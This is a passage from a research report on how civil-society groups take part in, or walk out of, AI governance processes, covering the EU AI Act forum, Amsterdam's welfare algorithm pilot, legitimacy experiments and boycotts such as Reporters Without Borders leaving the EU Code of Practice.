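The EU gives civil society more places than Canada or the UK do. Non-profits hold about a fifth of the seats on the AI Act's Advisory Forum, a larger share than they had on the 2018 expert group. Article 67 of the Act requires the forum to meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report. It also makes some bodies permanent members, including the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC.

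The forum's most useful right is probably the right to comment on requests for standards, because members can do so before drafting starts. But if each of the 174 members spoke for two minutes, it would take nearly six hours, and the standards organisations will also give their views on what the Commission should ask them to produce.

Groups that want to affect the standards themselves have to join the committees, and the cost of skilled staff limits how many do so more than any rule does. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that in June 2026 the EU gave final approval to postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028. A delay can help a group that has found a flaw in a draft, provided it can afford to keep someone on the committee for the extra months, as companies usually can.

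Gardhouse and colleagues argue that industry's part in standard-setting could weaken the limits on AI agents, systems that pursue complex goals with little human supervision. They infer this risk from how the Act works and haven't shown that companies have already weakened a particular standard. Outsiders would find that difficult to show without the committees' minutes.

That secrecy was part of the complaint that led the European Ombudsman to request more transparency in November 2026. The Ombudsman oversees EU institutions, so it can press the European Commission, which requested the standards, but not CEN and CENELEC, the private associations that write them. The office is also small, with about 75 staff and 492 new inquiries in 2025, according to The Brussels Times. Still, a complaint costs a campaign group far less than a committee seat, and this one produced a public finding that years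 of attending meetings might not have.

### Amsterdam's Participation Council

These bodies all consist mainly of professionals. Amsterdam, by contrast, has an advisory body for people on welfare, which opposed an AI system before the city tried it on real applicants. A June 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* reconstructed what happened.

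Amsterdam wanted a model called Smart Check to read welfare applications and flag those that should be investigated for possible fraud or error. Its officials knew the dangers from a scandal that brought down the national government in 2021, in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents, many of them from immigrant families, of childcare benefit fraud. So the city left nationality, gender and age out of the model's inputs, tested it for bias, hired outside reviewers, and took the plan to the Participation Council, whose 15 members include benefit recipients, advocates and people from non-profits. Dutch law requires cities to involve welfare recipients in this way, let them put subjects on the agenda, and give them the information they need.

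The council firmly opposed Smart Check. Members feared that it would discriminate, and they objected to the idea of the city using an algorithm to look for wrongdoing among people asking for help. The city went ahead with a pilot anyway.

An early version of the model had wrongly flagged applicants from immigrant backgrounds more often than others. The developers reweighted the training data, which largely removed the difference in tests. But when they ran the model on about 1,600 real applications in 2023, it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women instead. It was also no better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city ended the pilot late that year.

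The city ended the project because of the test results, and the council's advice evidently hadn't been enough. There is little sign that the council changed the outcome, since officials had planned to test for bias anyway. It may still have made the city more cautious, because officials who have overruled the people affected have a strong reason to check whether those people were right.

The case does not fit neatly with Pandey and Saxena's theory that consultations fail because official records have no place for an objection to the whole system. Amsterdam's officials heard that objection clearly and disagreed with it. The council had no power to stop them, and a better form for recording its views would not have changed that. The theory does help explain which objection survived. The city could measure discrimination, so it eventually answered the concern about it. If the pilot had shown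 no bias and caught more errors, the members who thought the whole idea was wrong would have had nothing left to support their case.

The council was not co-opted, since it didn't soften its position or give its approval. It was also right about discrimination, although the bias that ended the pilot affected different people from those most observers had worried about.

### Which features went with influence?

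| Body | Civil-society seats | Task | Duty towards the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group (from 2018) | About 7 of 52 | Ethics guidelines and policy advice | None |
| Canada's National Council (2026) | None, or 1 if Bengio counts | Advice on the AI strategy | None announced |
| UK assurance consortium (2026) | 1 of 8 core members | Voluntary professional standards | None announced |
| EU Advisory Forum (2026) | 36 of 174 | Advice on applying the AI Act | The Commission must consult it on requests for standards |
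| European AI standards committee | 9 percent in 2025 | Technical standards | National bodies decide by vote |
| Amsterdam's Participation Council | Benefit recipients, advocates and non-profits among its 15 members | Advice on welfare policy | The city must involve recipients but can overrule them |

The number of seats doesn't predict influence in these cases. The city of Amsterdam overruled its council, which had the membership campaigners usually ask for, while the EU expert group's work ended up in a law despite a membership they usually complain about.

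Timing and purpose explain the difference better. The expert group was writing for a Commission that was about to draft legislation and needed requirements to put in it. Amsterdam's council was commenting on a tool that officials already wanted to build. The Canadian council may be in a position like the expert group's, since the government has promised to keep revising its strategy. The signatories of the open letter therefore have good reason to want seats soon.

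It also seems to help when an advisory body has a legal role in the decision. Oakland's law requires the city council to consider the privacy commission's advice before approving surveillance technology, whereas Amsterdam could start its pilot despite objections from the body it had consulted. The EU forum's right to comment on requests for standards falls somewhere between the two, and nobody yet knows how much influence it gives the forum.

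A government gives up less by granting freedom to speak, and that freedom mattered in Brussels. Metzinger could publish an account of how the red lines disappeared, and readers could check parts of it because the group's drafts were public. His account didn't restore the red lines to the guidelines, but it gave later campaigners for a ban an example of what to look out for.

These findings rest on three bodies with known outcomes: the expert group, Oakland's commission and Amsterdam's council. They differ in much more than design, since one advised on a law for a whole continent and another on a single piece of software. The Canadian, British and newer European bodies are months old and have no known outcomes yet. Journalists and researchers also tend to write about advisory bodies that clashed with the governments they advised, so the evidence probably leaves out councils that quietly talked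 a ministry out of a bad idea or quietly approved one.

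## What do studies from other fields show about participation and legitimacy?

Campaign groups fear lending their names to bad decisions because they assume people care who took part. If the public doesn't notice whether a rights organisation helped write a rule, the body running the process gains little approval by inviting one. Researchers have tested this assumption most directly in climate politics, where civil-society groups have attended negotiations for decades.

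### Delegations with and without civil society

In 2011, about 70 percent of national delegations to the annual UN climate conference included someone from a civil-society organisation. In *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance*, Bernauer and Gampfer (2013) used survey experiments to study how the public views this. They recruited an international sample through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, so their respondents don't represent any country's population. They also counted business associations as civil society.

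In the first experiment, respondents filled five places on their country's delegation from a pool of government agencies and outside organisations. Most chose two or three from each group. According to Gampfer, it made no difference whether the researchers first told them that negotiations should be transparent and representative, told them that negotiations should be effective, or told them nothing. People seem to like the idea of civil society taking part without having a particular reason for it.

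The second experiment comes closest to testing whether outside groups lend their reputation to an official process by joining it. Some respondents saw a delegation made up only of officials, while others saw one that also included an environmental group, a scientific institution and a business association. Everyone rated how transparent and representative the negotiations would be, and whether the delegation had the skills to reach a good agreement. Ratings hardly differed between the two delegations. Respondents somewhat distrusted business representatives but rated environmental groups, scientists and officials about the same.

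Bernauer and Gampfer then showed people one of the two versions of the delegation, took their ratings, and asked them to imagine that its membership would change the following year. Ratings of transparency, representation and effectiveness "fell dramatically" when respondents imagined civil society losing its places, and rose substantially when those who had started with an all-government delegation imagined civil society joining.

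Civil society's presence therefore added almost nothing by itself, but a visible change in who took part mattered a lot. Most people probably don't know what a normal delegation looks like, so they need a comparison to judge one. The design may also exaggerate the effect, because people who answer the same questions before and after a single piece of news can guess what the researchers want to know.

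Respondents heard only that the delegation would no longer include civil society, not that groups had walked out and explained why. A walkout might damage a process more than a removal, since the groups would give reasons, or less, since the government could say that it had kept their places open.

Bernauer, Gampfer and colleagues (2017), in *Could More Civil Society Involvement Increase Public Support for Climate Policy-Making?*, ran a similar experiment in China with 932 respondents. Including civil society in the process improved ratings of transparency by 14 percent and of representation by 24 percent. Few Chinese civil-society organisations are independent of the government, so this result suggests that a process can gain approval by including groups that may be unable to oppose it.

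CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on this EU-funded research reports the same pattern across the experiments in India, the United States and China.

In *Civil Society and Global Environmental Governance* (2022), Caitlan Read partly repeated the second experiment in Germany and found that including civil society did raise legitimacy, mainly because respondents expected more expertise. This was a student thesis that relied partly on a convenience sample, so it is weak evidence against the original finding.

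Survey experiments in four countries suggest that reforms can increase trust in international organisations, but that trust in climate institutions depends on people's political beliefs and not on how the institutions work (Dellmuth 2019, *Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations?*). If so, adding a campaign group to a climate body would change few people's trust in it.

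### Do people accept decisions they oppose?

For co-optation to work, the host has to win acceptance for an outcome that people would otherwise resist. Higher ratings for transparency are not enough, and someone who thinks a delegation is representative may still oppose the treaty it signs.

*Fair Process Matters* reports that taking part in drafting a constitution had little effect by itself on whether people supported the result. But broader signs of a fair process could raise support significantly, whether or not public participation had changed the text. This is the best evidence here that a host can gain legitimacy without giving up any influence, which is what critics of tokenism fear.

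*AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 181 people who took part in group decisions through interviews, voting or both. Those who could see what others had said about their experiences thought decisions they had opposed were more legitimate. Their willingness to abide by a decision depended less on agreeing with it than on whether it felt justified and transparent. Some were harder to satisfy, and one admitted to questioning the process whenever a proposal failed. The experiment did not concern AI regulation, and its participants had a say themselves, whereas most people only hear that some organisation had one.

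Advocates of participation in AI often argue that it increases legitimacy. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) identifies 16 organisations that promote it as a way to increase public understanding and trust. One of them, the research institute Data & Society, writes that "people trust processes they understand and influence", but a place on a panel does not by itself give people understanding or influence.

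### What is known about AI rules?

No published experiment appears to have varied whether civil society helped make an AI rule and then measured whether people accept it. The closest is a survey experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, with 14,239 people in seven countries, including China, India and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in war. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology companies, and applied nationally or internationally, but none mentioned civil society.

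Respondents cared much more about a rule's purpose than about who wrote it. They preferred rules aimed at safety to rules aimed at innovation by 12 percentage points. They also preferred rules written by governments to those written by companies, but that gap was only about a quarter as large, and Brazilians slightly preferred companies.

But respondents could read that purpose in a single line. It is much harder to judge how strict a long technical code is, so the reputation that civil society groups lend it by taking part may matter more.

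*The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement* gives another reason to doubt that participation matters much to the public. More than 3,000 Germans chose between imaginary algorithms for predictive policing or for predicting skin cancer. They were willing to give up transparency and stakeholder involvement for a small increase in the share of real cases that the algorithm caught. Although these choices were about the design of a tool rather than the making of a law, they suggest that most people don't give participation high priority when it competes with results.

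In *The public legitimacy of artificial intelligence governance*, Lünich and Starke (2026) reviewed surveys from several countries and found that people care about performance and the distribution of benefits as well as transparency, fairness and accountability.

### Forty schemes with civil society on the board

Participation might still be worthwhile if it leads to better decisions, whatever the public thinks of it. Multi-stakeholder initiatives provide a long record on this. These are voluntary schemes in which companies and civil society jointly set standards, often for a single industry. Many certify products such as timber, coffee or palm oil. The schemes spread from the 1990s, after campaigns against sweatshops and deforestation, as a compromise between no regulation and mandatory rules.

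MSI Integrity, a non-profit that grew out of Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, reviewed 40 of these schemes in *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020). Over a decade, its researchers interviewed hundreds of people, observed meetings and analysed more than 1,500 pages of the schemes' policies and procedures. They concluded that the schemes had failed as a way to protect human rights, hold companies accountable or give victims a remedy.

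| Area | Finding |
|---|---|
| Standards | One of eight prominent supply-chain schemes required companies to pay a living wage by a fixed deadline |
| Inspection | Most schemes did not require any unannounced audits |
| Discipline | 11 of the 18 schemes that could discipline members listed those they had suspended or expelled |
| Complaints | 7 of the 27 schemes with a complaints procedure disclosed specific outcomes |
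| Results | 5 of the 20 oldest schemes had directly measured their effects on the people they were meant to protect in the previous five years |

Civil society had much stronger formal rights in these schemes than in almost any AI process. Of the schemes that disclosed who sat on their main decision-making body, 98 percent had both industry and civil society members on it. But groups that wanted a major reform had to win a majority or a consensus, which generally meant persuading some of the companies. Long procedures used up the groups' staff time, and opponents could delay a reform further. In the worst cases, companies that didn't want to deal with an abuse left the scheme.

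The people whose rights were at stake had even less power. Only 13 percent of the schemes gave board seats to affected groups such as farm workers, and none gave them a majority. MSI Integrity found that the campaign organisations on the boards were not equipped to substitute for these groups.

The schemes gained public approval. Governments mentioned them in at least 16 of 23 national plans on business and human rights, and many consumers relied on their labels. Those labels could easily mislead, because certified coffee might still involve serious abuses after the harvest, such as during washing or packaging.

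MSI Integrity has better evidence on how the schemes work than on what they achieved. A scheme that never measured its results may still have helped people, and the researchers couldn't observe what would have happened in each industry without one. They cited academic reviews that found benefits were sparse and often depended on local conditions. They also thought the schemes were useful for learning and building trust, which sometimes led to better outcomes where companies were committed.

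#### How defenders replied

In its *Response to MSI Integrity report*, ISEAL, the umbrella body for sustainability standards, agreed with MSI Integrity that such standards can't replace regulation and can achieve only so much on human rights by themselves. It cited more than 700 studies of standards and similar tools, and argued that they can make small farms more profitable and conserve tree cover. It also complained that MSI Integrity had paid too little attention to the differences between schemes.

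Bennett Freeman, who helped create or run four of the schemes, argued in the Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs* that their founders meant them to supplement governments that could not or would not act. Freeman also pointed out that it is hard to show that a scheme prevented an abuse, but admitted serious flaws. Trade unions had no part in governing the Fair Labor Association, which works on conditions in clothing supply chains. The Global Network Initiative, now active on AI, focused on how companies respond to government censorship and surveillance, and left out what companies do with their customers' data.

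The two sides disagree largely about what governments would have done without these schemes. A scheme did harm if it relieved pressure on a government that would otherwise have passed binding laws, but even a weak scheme may have been an improvement if the government would have done nothing. Neither side shows which case was more common.

### Does access bring influence?

The boards are an extreme case of access without much influence. Research on lobbying separates the two more systematically. In a field experiment published in 2016, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a campaign group that requested meetings with 191 US congressional offices. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the attendees were campaign donors, and told the others only that they were local constituents. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times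 as often when they expected donors. The experiment measures access cleanly, but it doesn't show whether the meetings changed any policy.

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues measured influence on 98 issues in Washington by comparing what each side wanted with what it got. About 60 percent of the lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. The two sides' resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure. Baumgartner and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards the status quo, since existing policy already reflects earlier contests and is harder to change than to defend.

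Spending money therefore seems to secure meetings more reliably than it changes policy. This is a reason to be careful about treating the number of meetings, with companies or civil society, as evidence of influence on policy.

The finding offers campaigners limited reassurance, because companies may use their resources to keep an issue from coming up at all, which a study of active issues would miss. Where no AI law exists, the status quo leaves companies free to act, so a bias towards it favours them. The bias helps civil society once a legislature has passed a law that the groups want to defend.

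### What carries over to AI

The delegation experiments suggest that a list of participants will not impress the general public much, especially since few people will see it. But a host may care more about a smaller audience, such as members of parliament and journalists, who may well look at which groups took part when they have little time to assess a technical code. None of these experiments tested such people. They could be more easily swayed than the public because they know the organisations' names, or less easily because they know how consultations work.

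Technical secrecy should make trusted names more important in AI. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that opacity prevents people from forming justified beliefs about AI systems. Outsiders know especially little about models that a company has not released. Outside checks may not solve this, since the MSI Integrity review found that auditors sometimes missed serious abuses even on farms and in factories they could visit. Released models are easier to check in one respect, because a researcher can put thousands of questions to a chatbot without the company's help, while a coffee drinker has no similar way to test for forced labour.

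Slow, consensus-based reform has greater drawbacks in AI because the technology changes quickly. A forestry standard can remain useful for years, but an AI company may replace a model before a committee agrees on how to test it. Survey results may also become outdated, since Lundgren and Tallberg expect public preferences to change as people experience AI's effects.

The multi-stakeholder schemes together had more than 10,000 member companies, so most could survive losing one. But only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so a single refusal can seriously weaken a voluntary agreement. *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy* (Erman and Furendal, 2026) also treats concentrated control as a central problem. However, a regulator can watch thirty companies much more closely than thousands of farms and factories, so having fewer companies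 could help civil society if the regulator has real powers.

The lesson about voluntary rules applies most directly to the summit commitments and the Partnership on AI, where companies can ignore a standard or leave. It applies less to the Code, which is backed by the AI Act. MSI Integrity recommended a similar combination, with voluntary standards supplementing public regulation.

Governments often don't respond to what people tell them in public consultations on AI. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared how Australia, Colombia and the United States asked for comments on AI risks and policy. They concluded that none of the three consultations was likely to build trust, because officials had neither sought out diverse views nor responded to the concerns they received. If they are right, a government that consults people only to gain their approval may fail to gain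 it.

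## Do groups achieve more by refusing or walking out?

Walkouts from AI processes have rarely changed the decision on their own, because the host could usually finish without the people who left. They have let groups keep their names off results they opposed, and have occasionally achieved more. But only a few cases are well documented, and in most of them other critics were also attacking the same plan.

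### Reporters Without Borders and the Code

Reporters Without Borders (RSF, from its French name) had told the EU what it wanted before the drafting began. RSF's *AI and the Right to Information* (2024) makes seven recommendations, some of them far beyond what a voluntary code for model providers could deliver.

| What RSF asked for in June 2024 | Could the Code grant it? | Final text, July 2025 |
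|---|---|---|
| Class AI systems that spread news as high-risk and make them promote reliable sources | No, the AI Act sets the high-risk categories | Nothing |
| Criminal penalties for publishing harmful deepfakes | No | Nothing |
| Make providers prevent non-consensual deepfakes | Partly | Non-consensual intimate images are among the example risks |
| Let media refuse the use of their work, and pay them for it | Refusal yes, payment no | Providers respect opt-outs when they crawl websites |
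| Independent evaluation of AI systems | Yes | Required for the most capable models, with exceptions |

RSF had also asked the AI Office to consult mainly independent researchers and public-interest groups. The office instead held its first workshop for companies before the first draft existed, so RSF had grounds to complain about the process from the start.

According to Corporate Europe Observatory, RSF raised the risks of deepfakes, propaganda and chatbots that routinely get facts wrong during the talks. On 2 April 2025, three weeks after the third draft came out, RSF announced that it was leaving. Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations* reports that RSF left because it thought the draft did too little to protect people's access to reliable information and technology companies had far too much influence over the drafting.

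RSF's director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said the draft did "not contain a single concrete provision" against the dangers AI poses to reliable information. *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (De La Feld, 2025) gives the fullest account of the exit. It quotes Bruttin's parting words, "Nous ne jouerons pas les idiots utiles" ("we will not play the useful idiots"), which are among the plainest statements of the fear of co-optation that any group has made in these processes.

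Bruttin exaggerated a little. The third draft did make providers assess the risk of harmful manipulation, which could cover some organised propaganda. But it had no firm rule about chatbots that invent news, which was a large part of RSF's case.

The final text is slightly better on this point. Providers must draw on its examples of possible systemic risks, which include risks to freedom of expression and information, and risks from false content. But the loophole for discrimination applies here too. Weak chatbots also make up quotations, so a company could probably decide that false news isn't a systemic risk and do nothing more about it under the Code.

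RSF's exit probably did not cause the improvement. Critics had already been attacking the draft publicly for almost two weeks when RSF left. On 21 March, the European Federation of Journalists and organisations of writers and translators wrote to Commissioner Virkkunen, condemning the draft as "toxic" and "industry-friendly". The lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act sent their letter on 25 March. A few days later, Fortune (2025) reported that major copyright holders thought the draft's requirements were too weak to help them. De La Feld's article leads with the lawmakers and presents RSF's departure as a second sign of trouble.

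In May, a French Senate committee adopted an opinion on the Code that mentions risks to "media freedom and information integrity", according to the Senate. Nothing in the opinion links it to RSF, though the senators may well have heard the group's arguments, since RSF is based in Paris. The European Commission (2025) replied on 18 August, more than a month after publishing the Code.

Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's New AI Code of Practice Means for Labeling Deepfakes* describes a separate EU code that now covers deepfake labelling. RSF's exit can't be credited for that either, because the AI Act already required deepfakes to be labelled when RSF published its demands. RSF had wanted the EU to go further, since a labelled deepfake can still hurt the person it shows.

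### What the groups that stayed were hoping for

Those who stayed mainly feared that the minimum requirements would fall without them, but they also had a longer-term reason. In their joint letter, published by CDT, they warned that providers could withhold information about optional risks from European companies building products on the providers' models, and that the draft would make a poor basis for later technical standards. A group that expects the wording to survive in other rules has more reason to keep arguing about it, even if it dislikes the Code.

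WITNESS is the best comparison with RSF because the two wanted similar things. WITNESS says its priorities were content authenticity, the information environment and rights protections. It stayed in the process and judged the final text an improvement. It got no more on false news than RSF did, since both ended up with the same text, but it could claim some part in the result.

Participants who stayed also got a late warning of the last changes, which the chairs presented at an online plenary on 3 July 2025. The next day, participants protested in a letter published by the European Writers' Council (2025) that the chairs had deleted the rules on public transparency. The chairs had told them that the AI Act gave no legal basis for such rules. The signatories replied that it did, and that the EU's founding treaties refer to a "right to information".

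The Code published six days after the letter contained a limited duty to release summaries of safety documents. Either the chairs had deleted only some of the transparency rules, or they restored something within a week because of the protest. If the protest worked, it illustrates what a group gives up by leaving, because RSF, whose whole case was about the right to information, had resigned its place three months earlier.

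Whether an organisation walked out made little difference to journalists' copyright demands. The European Federation of Journalists kept pressing the Commission and still lost. The federation complained that the separate template for training data summaries requires providers to list only the top 10 percent of the web domains they copied from. Hanna Möllers of the German journalists' association DJV concluded that the Commission had "finally caved in to the big tech companies".

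Most European rights groups still want seats in official processes. In April 2026, many of them signed Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, which protested that the Commission was taking too long to set up the AI Act's Advisory Forum. The signatories included Access Now, which had walked out of the Partnership on AI in 2020, and Amnesty International, whose Canadian sections had boycotted their own government's consultation six months before. Evidently, a group that leaves or boycotts one process may still want a seat in another.

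### The People's Consultation on AI

In October 2025, the Canadian government gave the public 30 days to comment on its next AI strategy, in what it called a "national sprint". Many groups refused to take part. Forty-one organisations, along with many academics and other individuals, signed their open letter, BCCLA's *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*. The organisations include civil liberties associations, PEN Canada, women's shelters, disability groups and an umbrella body for agencies that serve immigrants.

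They wanted the government to extend the deadline to 2 February 2026, appoint a more representative task force and rewrite the survey, which they considered slanted towards business. Until then they would "refuse to participate in and validate" the exercise. Some of them had already taken part in good faith in consultations on an earlier AI bill, and thought those consultations were just as flawed. That bill never became law.

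The signatories admitted that they didn't all agree about AI. They probably managed to form such a wide coalition partly because it is easier to agree that a survey is bad than to agree on a national strategy. One signatory, SCFP 3535, is a local of the Canadian Union of Public Employees, which had a seat on the government's task force. So at least one union was working both inside and outside the official process, whether or not anyone had planned it.

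The groups then organised the People's Consultation on AI, which opened in January 2026 with submissions due by 15 March (Carolino (2026), *People’s Consultation on AI offers alternative to 30-day public consultation*). People could write a basic or more expert submission, or hold a small gathering in their community (Future of Good, *People’s Consultation on AI launched as antidote to Canada’s 30-day rapid sprint*). Cynthia Khoo, a technology lawyer and one of the organisers, said the government's process had not seemed "like a fair fight" between ordinary groups and multibillion-dollar companies (Citizen Lab, *Want the Federal Government to Hear Your Thoughts on AI?* (2026)).

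The organisers kept the People's Consultation on AI open until 23 March and put the submissions online. On 30 March, Khoo emailed them to the prime minister, the responsible ministers and several parliamentary committees. By then the original open letter had 275 signatories. A participant, Marita (2026), forwarded Khoo's email to a mailing list in *Submissions from the People's Consultation on AI*. Twelve of the submissions came from community gatherings, and the rest from organisations and individuals. The submissions Marita looked at often dealt with regulation, the environment, privacy and copyright.

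Khoo wrote that these people's views were missing from the official process "due to lack of capacity and out of protest". So some groups that seemed to be boycotting the process were unable to answer in 30 days. The organisers' own delay supports their complaint about the deadline, since they had promised to publish submissions by 2 February and needed almost two months more.

The government closed its consultation on schedule, with more than 11,300 responses and 28 task-force reports, according to the unofficial AI Governance Tracker. ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI* complained that AI was assessing those responses in place of officials. Khoo had asked the government to acknowledge receipt of the alternative submissions, but there is no public sign that it replied. The national council that the government appointed in October 2026 has no member from a rights organisation.

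So the refusal denied the government some respected names, but the government could still claim wide participation. The groups had sent their open letter to the official consultation, which also received nearly 300 supplementary submissions, so the government may have counted their refusal as one more contribution. The groups did gain a public record in their own words, not limited to the survey's questions. That deals with the problem Pandey and Saxena describe, that official forms leave no place to object to the whole plan, but the record can influence officials only if they read it.

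### Pressure from groups with no seat

On 29 September 2026, a coalition of more than 60 civil-society organisations and experts called for an immediate worldwide moratorium on developing, deploying and selling frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press-freedom organisation that signed the call, published the full text in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026).

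They want governments to impose the moratorium and start negotiating a binding treaty, companies to stop at once, and investors to pause their funding. The moratorium would last until five conditions are met:

1. Independent assessors certify each advanced model before release, including its containment and shutdown mechanisms.
2. Companies disclose what they spend on safety, along with serious incidents and failed tests.
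3. Companies have a legal duty to prevent harm to people and the environment, with criminal liability for executives.
4. Governments ban capabilities that nobody can reliably control, such as AI that keeps improving itself faster than people can contain it.
5. Governments strictly control the use of AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

The open letter before the Bletchley summit asked governments to focus less on speculative dangers and more on present harms. The 2026 signatories mention both a possible threat to humanity's existence and current problems such as fraud and lost entry-level jobs. Many of them work on labour, gender or racial justice, yet they want something that people worried about extreme risks have wanted for years. The division between the two camps is at least less clear than it was.

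By early December, no government appeared to have imposed such a moratorium. Other groups wanted something much milder, including the 80 endorsers of the MAP-AI letter, published three days after the call.

Public Citizen, an American consumer-advocacy organisation, and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026). They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

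The case is less than a month old. It differs from an open letter mainly in that the companies have to answer it. If a judge lets it go ahead, the plaintiffs could also demand internal documents, which no AI advisory board has had a clear right to see. Staying outside has drawbacks here too, since a lawsuit is expensive and a loss could set a precedent that helps the companies.

### Do radicals outside help moderates inside?

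Campaigners often defend extreme demands by saying they make other people's demands look reasonable. The NAACP's experience in the 1960s fits this idea, but other causes are hard to rule out in a historical case. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran the main experimental test, reported in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*.

Researchers ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Everyone read about a moderate group, always described the same way, and another group in the same movement. The researchers varied whether the second group had radical aims and whether it used radical tactics, such as destroying property. People supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, because the moderates seemed less extreme by comparison and were easier to identify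 with. Radical aims did not have this effect.

A survey on real protests had a similar result. In November 2022, the British climate group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway around London for several days. For *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) questioned 1,415 people before and after the protests. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a conventional environmental organisation.

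Radical groups themselves tend to lose public support when they use such tactics. In *The Activist's Dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments on actions such as blocking highways and vandalising property. In all six, people supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics, and in five they also became less supportive of its cause. These results are compatible with radical tactics increasing support for moderate groups, because someone can dislike the people blocking a road, warm to a group that stays off it, and still care less about the issue.

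The experiment by Simpson and colleagues may disappoint AI campaigners. The moratorium call and the lawsuit have radical aims, but an open letter and a court filing are conventional tactics, and the researchers found no benefit to moderates from that combination. All these studies also measured public opinion, and a minister who already knows both groups may react differently.

The order of events in 2026 doesn't fit the theory well either. In July, more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies asked for an international framework that could slow frontier AI (Hsiao, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*, 2026). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to coordinate a slowdown, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly supported the idea (Deccan Chronicle, *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI*, 2026). The moratorium call came after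 both, and its signatories used the developers' admissions as evidence, as did the plaintiffs in November. If anything, industry insiders had made the radicals' demand look more reasonable.

### Does someone more pliable take the empty seat?

The usual argument against leaving is that the people who leave can be replaced. The clearest example is Axon, which replaced its ethics board with a council under one of its own executives. Axon could do this because it controlled the appointments.

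The argument applies poorly to processes without fixed seats. The European Commission put the number of stakeholders in the Code process at around 1,000, so RSF's departure left no vacancy to fill. The fear there was that nobody would make RSF's arguments after it left. The text on fundamental rights became somewhat stronger after RSF's departure, but ARTICLE 19, CDT and others were still there to argue for it, so this is weak evidence of what would have happened if they had all left.

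An older American case comes closer to testing that. In 2014, the US Commerce Department convened companies and privacy groups to write a voluntary code on facial recognition. In June 2015, nine privacy and consumer organisations, including CDT, EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union, walked out together. After 16 months, they had failed to get companies to agree even that a company should need consent to identify by name someone walking down a public street who had never heard of the company.

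The remaining participants finished the guidelines, which included no general requirement for consent, a year later. This supports the view that an industry-dominated process will continue after civil society groups leave. But the groups had been losing the argument before they left, so it doesn't show that their departure made the guidelines worse. Illinois had required consent by law since 2008. In 2021, a federal judge in California approved a $650 million settlement under that law for Facebook users in Illinois whose faces the company had scanned without asking.

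Sometimes the host shuts down the body. Google dissolved its AI ethics council in 2019 after employees protested and one invited member refused to serve, and did not replace it. This prevents a friendlier group from replacing the one that refused or left, but it also leaves the host without outside advice.

### Timing, numbers and whether the host needed them

| Exit | When they left | Who left | Did the host need them? | What followed |
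|---|---|---|---|---|
| US facial recognition talks, 2015 | Before there was an agreed text | Nine groups together | No | The others finished the guidelines |
| Partnership on AI, 2020 | Four years after its founding | Access Now | No | The Partnership carried on |
| Axon's ethics board, 2022 | Days after the drone announcement | Nine of twelve members | For its credibility | Axon paused the drone, then set up a weaker council |
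| The Code, 2025 | After the last written comments | RSF | No | The Commission published the Code in July |
| Canada's AI consultation, 2025 | During the 30 days | 41 organisations and many individuals | No | The government closed it on schedule |

The Canadian groups and the American privacy groups each left together in large numbers, but had little visible effect on either process. Axon's advisers were fewer, but they made up most of a board the company had cited as proof of its good intentions. Even then, Axon was already facing public criticism, and it gave up little by pausing a device that was years from working.

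The effect is clearer in a case outside technology. In August 2017, business executives and union leaders began resigning from President Trump's manufacturing council over his response to a white nationalist rally in Charlottesville. Two days after the first of these resignations, Trump closed that council and another business forum. Both existed largely to associate the president with well-known people, so there was little reason to keep them once those people were leaving.

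Timing affects what a group loses more than what it wins. RSF lost little by leaving in April 2025 because it had already been able to comment on all three drafts, but that also left it with little to bargain with. The Canadian groups refused at the start, when they might still have influenced the strategy, and gave up whatever their evidence could have added to the official record.

Companies handled the same choice differently during the Code talks. Early in 2025, while the chairs could still rewrite the text, Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. The next draft gave companies much of what they wanted. After the Commission published the Code in July, Google signed it and Meta still refused.

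## How can a group decide whether to join, on what terms, and when to leave?

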